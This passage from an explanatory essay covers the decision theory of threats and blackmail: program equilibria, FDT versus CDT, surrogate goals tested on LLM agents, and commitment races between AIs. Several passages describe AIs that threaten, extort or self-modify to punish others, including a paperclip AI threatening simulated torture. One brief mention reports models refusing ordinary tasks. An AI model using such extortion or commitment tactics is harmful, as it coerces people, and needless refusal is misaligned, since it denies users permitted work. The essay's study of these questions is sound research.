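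Some pairs are stable, however. In one, the threatener always carries out its threat, and the target simulates it and pays by default. In another, the target always refuses, and the threatener simulates her and spares her by default. These are the two cases in the earlier table where the side with a fixed program got the outcome it preferred. Random stopping makes the simulating programs usable, but each side still does better if the other simulates.

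### Later work on games with simulation

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program has two opponents to simulate and starts almost two new simulations on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out which round of the imaginary repeated game it is in. It simulates the others in earlier rounds by giving them the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so the simulations have to end.

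With this shared randomness, such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than her threat point. In the running example, this includes every arrangement in which the target sometimes pays, sometimes refuses, and is never harmed. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that only simulate cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's text comparisons can.

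*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers players who can all watch a joint simulation of their situation, where the simulation may itself contain further simulations. It shows that this setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. Repeated games are known to have many equilibria, so the equivalence doesn't narrow down the outcome of a threat. The result also requires that the players can't tell a simulation from reality, because otherwise they could behave well only when simulated.

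In other models, only one side can simulate the other, and doing so lowers its payoff. According to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), if the payoffs contain no ties, there is no equilibrium in which that side always simulates, for much the same reason that Várdy's follower looked only some of the time.

The outcome also depends on what a simulation reveals about an agent that acts at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes a simulation that reveals only the odds from one that reveals the exact action. A target who learns only the odds will pay the threatener that carries out its threat 21% of the time. A target who can foresee the exact action pays only in the 21% of cases where refusing would bring the harm, and safely refuses in the rest. The threatener then earns 21 on average instead of 100, so it would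 do better to make the harm certain.

### Looking for a proof

An agent can try to prove something about what another program will do instead of running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

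Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so we might expect them to wait for each other and both defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second one does, and let □A mean that A has a proof. The argument has five steps:

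1. From the programs' code, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. Neither has to run the other, so there is no endless chain.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but the result also holds for programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof assistant Lean to check results about these programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot also cooperates with Oesterheld's randomly stopping program, although the two work quite differently.

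This proof leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't use the payoffs, and it works for any two actions that the programs search for in this way. We can see what this means for threats by writing four pairs of proof-searching programs for the running example.

| Threatener | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spares her unless it can prove she will pay | Refuses unless she can prove it would harm her | It keeps to its threat and she pays |
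| Carries out the threat unless it can prove she will refuse | Pays unless she can prove it would spare her | It drops the threat and she refuses |
| Carries out the threat unless it can prove she will refuse | Refuses unless she can prove it would harm her | She refuses and it harms her |
| Spares her unless it can prove she will pay | Pays unless she can prove it would spare her | She pays, though it would have spared her |

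The argument for the FairBots applies unchanged to the first two pairs, with "cooperates" replaced by "carries out" and "pays", or by "spares" and "refuses". Löb's theorem gives opposite results for the two pairs because their programs search for proofs of opposite statements.

The last two pairs fail for a different reason. To prove that a stubborn target will refuse, the threatener would have to prove that the target's own search for a proof will find nothing. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of this kind can never prove that a statement has no proof within it. Both searches therefore fail, and both programs fall back on their defaults. If both defaults are to take a hard line, the result is the outcome both agents wanted to avoid.

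The first two pairs are not equilibria either. If the threatener spares the target unless it can prove she will pay, she can avoid both paying and being harmed by always refusing. If the target pays unless she can prove the threatener would spare her, the threatener can collect by always carrying out its threat. As with simulation, a fixed program does well against one that searches for a proof.

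Barasz and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wrote that in other games, programs like FairBot turn the original problem into a coordination or bargaining problem, which their method can't resolve. They also showed that no program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent could reward or punish any feature of its code. For example, a threatener might punish only targets who refuse to pay on principle.

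### Oracles that answer at random

Some predictions seem impossible even with unlimited time. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. If both players were predictable and each could foresee the other's choice, whoever was going to lose would switch, making the prediction false.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this contradiction with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An agent can ask it whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than a given number, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the number, in which case it may answer at random.

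A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that CDT agents who use a reflective oracle to predict each other will play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Whether the target in the running example pays or refuses therefore depends on which oracle the players use.

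The first outcome is the equilibrium that Selten's stricter standard excludes, in which the threatener plans a punishment it never has to impose. Because the plan doesn't affect its payoff, even a threatener that follows CDT is indifferent, and the oracle can answer its question either way. If the oracle's answers lead the threatener to plan to carry out the threat more than 20% of the time, the target does best to pay, so whether the threat works depends on how the oracle breaks the tie.

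The tie disappears if there is any chance that the target will refuse by mistake. Planning to spare her is then strictly better for the threatener, so the oracle's answer has to reflect that plan, and she can safely refuse.

A computer can approach a reflective oracle by steadily improving its guesses, though no ordinary computer can act as one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs strategies that a computer can approach in the same way. These strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run, even if the players don't know at first what game they are in. This helps explain how two agents could come to predict each other, but in a game with several equilibria they could still end up in any of them.

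### The baron and the countess

The agents' payoffs and their ability to predict each other don't settle the outcome, so it may depend on how each uses its predictions. Yudkowsky presented a model of this at a small workshop on decision theory in 2010. In another participant's retelling, a baron blackmails a countess over their affair. Each would lose 100 if he revealed it, and she can pay him 10 to keep quiet.

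The baron considers four tactics. For each one, he imagines that the countess knows he has adopted it and makes her best response.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's response | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay | Pays | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal it whatever she does | Doesn't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal it | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |

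He chooses blackmail, and she pays. Carrying out the threat would lose him ten times what he is asking for, but this doesn't put him off, because he expects never to have to do it. He could threaten to burn down his own palace as well. (If she might fail to pay, the cost would matter again. He would lose money on average if she failed more than one time in eleven.)

The baron wins because the countess takes his tactic as given and responds to it, while he treats her response as depending on his tactic. She may understand him perfectly, though Yudkowsky's statement that the baron had a "superior epistemic vantage" makes it sound as if he knows more than she does.

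If their positions were reversed, she would win. She would compare the policies of paying and never paying, and the baron would take her policy as fixed. If he knows she will never pay, he does best to keep quiet, so she would choose never to pay and lose nothing. They can't both be in the stronger position, because each would be choosing a policy on the false assumption that the other took it as fixed.

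The baron's advantage also depends on whom he is dealing with. The countess's brother, an archduke, could announce that he will shoot the baron if he blackmails her. If the baron takes this as a fact, he gives up the blackmail, even though he still has the advantage over the countess. The model shows only that the baron can blackmail a countess who reasons in this way, and it doesn't rule out her reasoning differently.

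### When better prediction makes things worse

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent can end up in the countess's position by being too good at predicting. *Example decision theory problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this variant "agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits the writer Gary Drescher with a statement of it and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model.

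Here the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general terms how she makes decisions. The agent has a much more powerful computer, which she uses to simulate the predictor exactly and learn whether box B contains the million. She then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, since that gets her an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves box B empty. If her computer had been too slow to run the simulation, she might have taken only box B and found the million inside.

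One reply is that the agent is being inconsistent. If she treats the predictor's choice as settled because she can calculate it, she should treat her own choice as settled too, since it follows just as surely from how she reasons. Her simulation includes the predictor's general description of her, so it shows what follows from being an agent who takes both boxes. She could instead decide to take only box B whatever the simulation showed, and a predictor that understood this about her would fill the box.

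The target of a threat can make the same mistake. Suppose she can simulate the threatener perfectly, and the threatener knows only that she will do so and then choose her best response to the result. The threatener adopts a policy of carrying out threats. She sees this policy, treats it as fixed, and gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* described the same advantage for the worse predictor.

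Alice was in this position when she read Bob's program and decided to leave him the money. She treated his program as fixed, but whoever wrote it, or Bob when he chose his policy, may have assumed that she would do so. If she was going to keep her money whatever she read, and Bob could work this out, he had nothing to gain by punishing her. Each therefore wants the other to treat their policy as fixed, which gives both a motive to commit before they have finished working out what the other will do.

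## Should the target refuse?

A threatener that can predict its target's response gains nothing by threatening someone who would never give in. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a target should sometimes refuse even after a threat has arrived and refusing is certain to ruin her. Their main example is Mechanical Blackmail.

### Mechanical Blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the target. He has written a program that would publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program, only the target can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. He predicts perfectly how she would respond, and starts the program only if she would pay. She receives his letter, so the program is running. Should she pay?

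Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they reason like this, so he threatens them. If they could bind themselves beforehand to refuse, they would pay to do so.

A follower of FDT refuses to pay. She considers each answer her decision procedure could give to such letters, and supposes that the blackmailer has foreseen it. If the answer is "pay", he starts the program and she loses $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", he never starts it and she loses nothing. She would therefore refuse even with the letter in her hand, and the blackmailer knows this, so he never sends it.

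Refusing is riskier if the blackmailer makes mistakes. He might always threaten a target who would pay, but occasionally misjudge one who wouldn't and threaten her too.

| Chance that he threatens a refuser | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |

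A follower of FDT refuses at an error rate of 0.09% and pays if the rate is above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%.)

The break-even rate is the demand divided by the damage. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an earlier version in which a researcher demands $100 million from an AI that trades stocks, and the damage is $150 million. In that version, refusing is the better policy unless the researcher threatens more than two-thirds of refusers by mistake. In the running example, the break-even rate is one in five. The greater the damage relative to the demand, the better the threatener must be at recognizing refusers for refusing to be the better policy.

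Mechanical Blackmail doesn't address why anyone would carry out a failed threat. Like one of Schelling's machines, the blackmailer's program can't be stopped after a refusal. He would stop it if he could, since publication would lose him a thousand times what he asked for. So the case doesn't show whether a threatener that is free to reconsider has any reason to carry out the threat.

The case also assumes that the blackmailer adapts to the target's policy and does not send the letter if she would refuse. If he sent it to everyone regardless of their policies, a follower of FDT would pay, because a policy of refusing would not have stopped him from sending it.

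Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, XOR Blackmail, contains no threat despite its name. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: she has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. The predictor never harms her, so the case is about how to react to news and has little bearing on threats.

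### When the threat has already arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), called FDT's advice about blackmail insane. Schwarz had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. (Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.)

In Schwarz's example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. You are certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Perhaps the blackmailer would have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses, but he hasn't left you alone, and you can no longer choose that outcome.

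One commenter objected that a follower of FDT could never be in this position, because the blackmailer would have foreseen her refusal. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. Another commenter pointed out that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. This is true, but it only narrows the range of cases Schwarz can use. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends paying the $1 when the blackmailer threatens more than one refuser in a million by mistake. If he makes fewer mistakes than that, FDT recommends refusing and being ruined.

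A LessWrong user, dxu, defended FDT by arguing that the reader of the letter could be either the real target or a hypothetical version of her that exists only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that her decision settles which she is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. If the blackmailer made his prediction by running a detailed simulation, the target would have some reason to doubt that she is real, and even a follower of CDT might refuse in order to influence him. But she has no such reason if the blackmailer just knows her well.

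Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT end up better off. Schwarz replies that whether they do depends on which people we compare. Among those who have already received a threat, the ones who pay do much better. Schwarz accepts that refusers may do better over a whole lifetime because they receive fewer threats, but thinks a fairer test of a decision theory is how well it handles a wide range of problems, however they came about.

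Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit they can't define this class precisely. In June 2026, the essay *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* revived the complaint with the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply pointed out that, for any decision theory, one can invent a world that punishes its believers.

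Schwarz also suggests protecting a target from blackmail by giving her a strong sense of pride. In the running example, if defying a committed threatener is worth more than 400 to her, she will refuse even if she follows CDT, and a threatener that knows this will leave her alone. Her pride makes her refusal believable, as temper does for an angry threatener's threats. But a proud target also refuses a threatener that never considered her policy, whereas a follower of FDT would pay it and lose 400 less.

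### A bomb in the box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what each of your options will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result. A target who is certain that harm will follow a refusal should therefore give in.

In MacAskill's example of how FDT breaks this principle, you have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she expected you to go right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what you did.

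FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb, because a policy of taking it saves $100 in almost every case and almost never kills you. But you can see the bomb, so you know that you are in the exceptional case.

The researcher Abram Demski defended this choice in the comments. He argued that we should judge a policy by how well we would expect it to do before the agent observed anything. He held that a decision problem must include an account of how agents get into it, and that on this problem's account, someone who goes left is astronomically unlikely to face the bomb. MacAskill had objected that, by this standard, you should eat an avocado sandwich because you once expected to like it, even after discovering that you prefer hummus. Demski replied that the best policy is to eat whichever one you turn out to like, so you can still use what you learn.

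That answers the point about sandwiches, but not the point about the bomb. Anyone who thinks only the remaining options matter won't care how well the policy would have done in cases that didn't happen. The same disagreement arises, with less at stake, when a target has received a blackmail letter.

Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for threats. A predictor doesn't need to model your decision procedure, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would probably treat this as a mere correlation, like the smoking lesion. Suppose a blackmailer threatens Scots because most Scots pay. A Scottish target whose policy is to refuse will still be threatened, and will then suffer for refusing. Her policy protects her only if the blackmailer's prediction depends on it, just as a policy of carrying out threats earns the threatener money only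 if the target's forecast depends on that policy.

### Separating the act from the policy

MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge acts and characters separately. Paying can be the right act once a threat has arrived, even though it is right to be the sort of person who wouldn't pay. Lewis said much the same about a threatener's intention to punish and the later punishment, and Parfit about drugs that make people ignore threats.

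The July 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts this separation but tries to keep FDT's advice. Nearly everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse if you can do so before a blackmailer makes his prediction. The essay proposes that you bind yourself now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind yourself to earlier. You would then refuse blackmail without having to believe that refusing is rational when you are threatened. The philosopher Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory gives nearly the same instruction.

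The essay applies this to the bomb case, where its imagined agent weeps for a while and then takes the left box out of loyalty to its earlier self. Whether a real person could keep such a commitment is an empirical question, as the essay acknowledges. A blackmailer has more reason to care about that question than about whether refusing is rational, because he only needs to know what his target will do.

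### Giving in some of the time

A target can pay sometimes and refuse other times. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends paying at random, just rarely enough that threatening the target loses money on average.

The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to make the fair offer. You still get $4 most of the time. Yudkowsky described this solution in a work of fiction, and Samin extends it to threats.

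The break-even point is the same as for a policy of punishing people who predicted it. So in the running example, threatening a target is unprofitable if she pays less than one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time.

The target's gain from this flexibility depends on how much the threatener loses by harming her. In the table, the demand is always 100 and the harm is always 500.

| Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | Target can safely pay up to | Her average loss if someone threatens her anyway |
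|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% of the time | 464 |
| 100 | 50% of the time | 300 |
| 1,000 | 91% of the time | 136 |

A target who never pays would lose 500 in every row. Paying occasionally saves her little when the threatener would lose little by harming her, but when he would lose a lot, she can pay nearly every time and still make threats unprofitable. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 if she refused, so she could pay 999 times in 1,000 and he would still lose a dollar on average. If he threatened her anyway, she would lose about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing. This considerably weakens Schwarz's objection, because a target who follows this policy almost always does what Schwarz recommends.

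But the policy requires her to know the threatener's payoffs. If she thinks the threatener would lose 100 by carrying out the threat, when it would lose only 10, she will pay almost half the time, and the threatener will gain about 45 on average. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about these payoffs never to give in. If she has a rough idea of them, she should choose a probability of paying that is low enough to be safe on any plausible estimate. Someone worried about a future superintelligence knows very little about what it would gain from her or lose by punishing her, so in practice this advice comes close to never paying.

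The threatener must also be unable to foresee the result of the target's random choice. If it can foresee the result, it will threaten her only when she is going to pay. In the running example, it would then collect about 9 on average and never have to carry out a threat, whereas it would get nothing from a target who never paid.

### "Never yield" against "always punish"

If a target can protect herself by always refusing, a threatener could try to profit by always punishing refusal, expecting sensible targets to notice this and give in. When two agents with these fixed policies meet, the threatener carries out the threat, and each can blame the other for failing to adapt.

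One reply is that the target's policy is less demanding than the threatener's. If the threatener adapts to her policy, it gets 0, the same as it would have had without her, whereas she loses 100 if she adapts to its policy. This may show that she has the better moral claim, but it doesn't show that the threatener will respect that claim.

Whether either policy does well depends on what kinds of opponent it meets. Suppose some threateners always punish, and the rest threaten only targets who would pay. The break-even points are the same as before. The target does better by refusing if fewer than one in five threateners always punish. A threatener that can't tell targets apart does better by always punishing if more than one in eleven targets pay.

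Refusing can therefore sustain itself when every target refuses, and punishing can sustain itself when every threatener punishes, much like the two simplest equilibria of the program game. With these numbers, refusing is the more fragile policy, because punishing becomes profitable once about 9% of targets pay, whereas refusing becomes worthwhile only when more than 80% of threateners would back down.

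Mistakes do more damage in the world where everyone punishes than in the world where nobody does. If a target accidentally refuses where everyone punishes, the two sides lose 510 between them. If she accidentally pays where nobody punishes, she loses 100 and the other side gains 100, so there is no net loss. Agents who might be on either side of a threat would therefore have a reason to prefer the world where targets refuse and nobody punishes. But this is a weak argument to use on a future AI, which has no reason to fear threats from people who died before it existed.

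In the discussion of Samin's essay, participants asked how to treat a "stone", meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed. Samin thought that a target should get out of a stone's way, as she would for a falling boulder, if her policy makes no difference to how many stones she faces. In Samin's view, refusing makes sense only if somebody threw the stone because they expected the target to give in. Another participant agreed that an agent which had disabled its own ability to reconsider, purely to make the target give in, would be either somebody's tool or part of a hostile environment.

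So the target can usefully ask whether this threatener would still be threatening her if people like her never paid. But if targets use this test, threateners have a reason to disguise themselves as boulders. Samin tries to prevent this by having the target respond to what a threatener does and ignore how its mind works. A target who follows that rule will sometimes refuse a real boulder and be hurt without gaining anything by refusing.

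### Telling threats from trades

A target who refuses threats has to distinguish them from what Schelling called warnings. A bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage is only giving a warning, and refusing to pay on principle would not stop the repossession.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written about extortion on LessWrong, is among those who distinguish threats from trades by comparing them with a baseline in which the two parties never interact. The running example counts as a threat by this test, because carrying out the threatener's plan would leave both sides worse off than if they had never met.

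This baseline is harder to find when the parties share a world. Suppose a country says it will dam a river unless its downstream neighbour pays it not to. The country is offering to sell something if it would have built the dam anyway for its own use, but it is making a threat if it drew up the plans only to collect the money, and the neighbour sees the same plans in both cases.

A threatener can also change what is in its own interest. An extortionist who hires a sadist, or builds a machine that enjoys hurting people who refuse, can say that the harm is no longer a sacrifice for whoever carries it out. The comparison therefore has to start before anyone created those preferences to extract payment. Samin's policy for the ultimatum game uses a more demanding baseline, a fair division of the gains. Under that policy, people who disagree about fairness will sometimes reject each other's honest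 offers.

Roko's AI is an easier case. If it didn't want to influence people in the past, it would have no reason to use resources to punish them, so its proposal is a threat under any of these baselines.

### Making the threat harmless

All these refusal policies leave some chance that the harm will happen. A surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann described in 2017, is meant to make the harm less bad. The target hands her decisions to an agent that cares about something she doesn't, so that threateners can threaten that instead of something she values.

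*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and is as likely as before to get her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

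With a surrogate goal, the target's agent in the running example would treat the threatener's burning 10 as if it were a harm of 500. The threatener would be paid just as often and would lose the same 10 when it wasn't paid, so it has no reason to object. Unlike a policy of never paying, a surrogate goal doesn't require the target to win a contest over who adapts to whom, but it doesn't reduce her payments.

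A surrogate goal works only if the threatener knows about it and believes it is real. Even then, the threatener has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well. The target could give it a reason by making her agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm. But a threatener that hadn't noticed the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals and might carry out more real harm.

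Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore.

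They compared four methods, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, or further training on examples, so that the model answers surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then answers the translation in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals;
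- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers to estimate how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning made the model's responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo often refused to do the translation, so the three-step procedure produced usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

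The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 if it didn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because Opus refused more questions.

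These models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the researchers had to write special instructions to get sensible behaviour from them. Without these instructions, some models never gave in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might go to the police or run advertisements of her own. Nobody played the threatener, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would accept the harmless substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

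## Is it safer to commit before modelling the other agent?

A target who works out the threatener's policy and then chooses her best response to it gives the threatener a reason to threaten her. She might avoid this by committing to refuse before she studies the policy.

Free information can't normally make a target worse off if the threatener's policy is the same whether or not she models the threatener, because she can ignore whatever doesn't help her. But if the threatener threatens only targets who model it and then pay, modelling it costs her 100 that she would otherwise have kept.

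### Chicken

The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and a driver who swerves loses face. In the table, Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Bob chooses first and can predict perfectly how Alice will respond to what she sees. If she looks at his move and then does whatever is best for her, she will swerve when he dares, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Bob foresees this, so he dares. But if Alice had thrown her steering wheel out of the window before looking, he would have foreseen that too, and swerved. Being free to respond to his move therefore leaves her worse off by 1, and she would accept a loss of up to 1 to get rid of the wheel in time.

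She can't protect herself as easily by looking first and promising to ignore what she sees. Once she has seen Bob dare, ignoring it means crashing, and Bob doesn't expect her to do that.

Unfortunately, Bob can throw out his steering wheel too. If both drivers do it before looking, each loses 10.

### Racing to be first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could end up like these two drivers. He was writing about agents that judge options only by their expected consequences, even if they face those options because of someone's past bad behaviour. He called such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

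When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way. In this argument, who commits first depends on what each agent knows about the other when it decides, not on the date. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, makes choices along the way, and gives in to any commitments it has already learned about. Suppose one agent lives in 2100 and the other in 2300. If the earlier agent works out what the later one will insist on before deciding what to do, and the later one decides without considering the earlier one, the later agent has committed first.

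Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns much about the other. Kokotajlo compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Both would do well if they let it grow for a long time, but each wants to end the game just before the other does. Agents in a commitment race would similarly do better if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

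Committing before modelling the other agent can be disastrous even if both agents only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and then each modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into an all-out war.

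Both solutions are standard ideas of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. They can differ a lot. Suppose the first AI can gain its maximum of 100 while leaving the second with 50, and each further unit for the second reduces the first's gain by 2, until the second reaches its maximum of 100.

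| Solution | First AI | Second AI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4,444 |

If the first AI favours the Nash solution, it will regard any demand above 50 from the second AI as bullying. The second AI favours the other solution, so it insists on 66.7 and regards the first AI's demand for 100 as bullying, though neither would call its own demand aggressive.

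Kokotajlo argued that even clever agents could be this careless, because the pressure to go first would make them commit much sooner than they otherwise should, when they might not yet be wise. People rarely get into such fights, but they also can't bind themselves very well, whereas an AI could do so by rewriting its code. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and pointed out how badly this could have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked.

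He wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but by September 2020 he had added a note calling them one of the most important things to think about. His argument is strongest if most agents are cowards as well as bullies. If most have learned or evolved a strong dislike of being pushed around, an agent that rushes to become a bully will mainly get into fights.

### A solution that lasted four days

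In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that there was no need to rush into commitments. The post imagines a happy future in which people ask a friendly superintelligence to simulate other ways history might have gone. In one simulation they find an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI knows it may be in a simulation, and it warns whoever is running it that it, or something like it elsewhere in the universe, will one day simulate them and torture them if they aren't making paperclips. They check the AI's code and find that the threat is sincere.

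According to the post, these people made a simple mistake. Before running any simulations, they should have committed to never giving in. The paperclip maker would then have found that threatening them was useless.

On this view, an agent can take as long as it likes to choose its commitments, provided it doesn't simulate the other agent first or think for so long, with so much computing power, that nobody else can work out what it decided. An agent might also be so simple that anyone who thinks about it sees at once that it will never compromise. The author argued that such an agent would either be too stupid to have any power or be the creation of someone cleverer, in which case the real negotiation is with its creator.

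If both agents commit before modelling each other, their commitments may still clash. An added rule is meant to limit the losses when the clash is small. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's pie for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

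They start with 50% each, and the first part of the rule reduces this to 49%. Each is now 2 points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share, leaving 48%. This makes the shortfall 3 points, so they destroy a little more, and so on. The shares settle at 47%. If *x* is the final share, it has to satisfy

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. The clash has destroyed 6% of the pie.

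The extra punishment is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in case the other side asked for only 30%. If the other side wanted 51%, the gambler would still get 49%, as much as it could have got by asking for less. When both sides use the full rule, a gambler who demands 70% from an agent that wants 51% gets 28%, and the other agent gets 9%.

But the same rule makes larger clashes very expensive. The table shows what happens if both sides make the same demand.

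| Each side demands | Each ends up with | Pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

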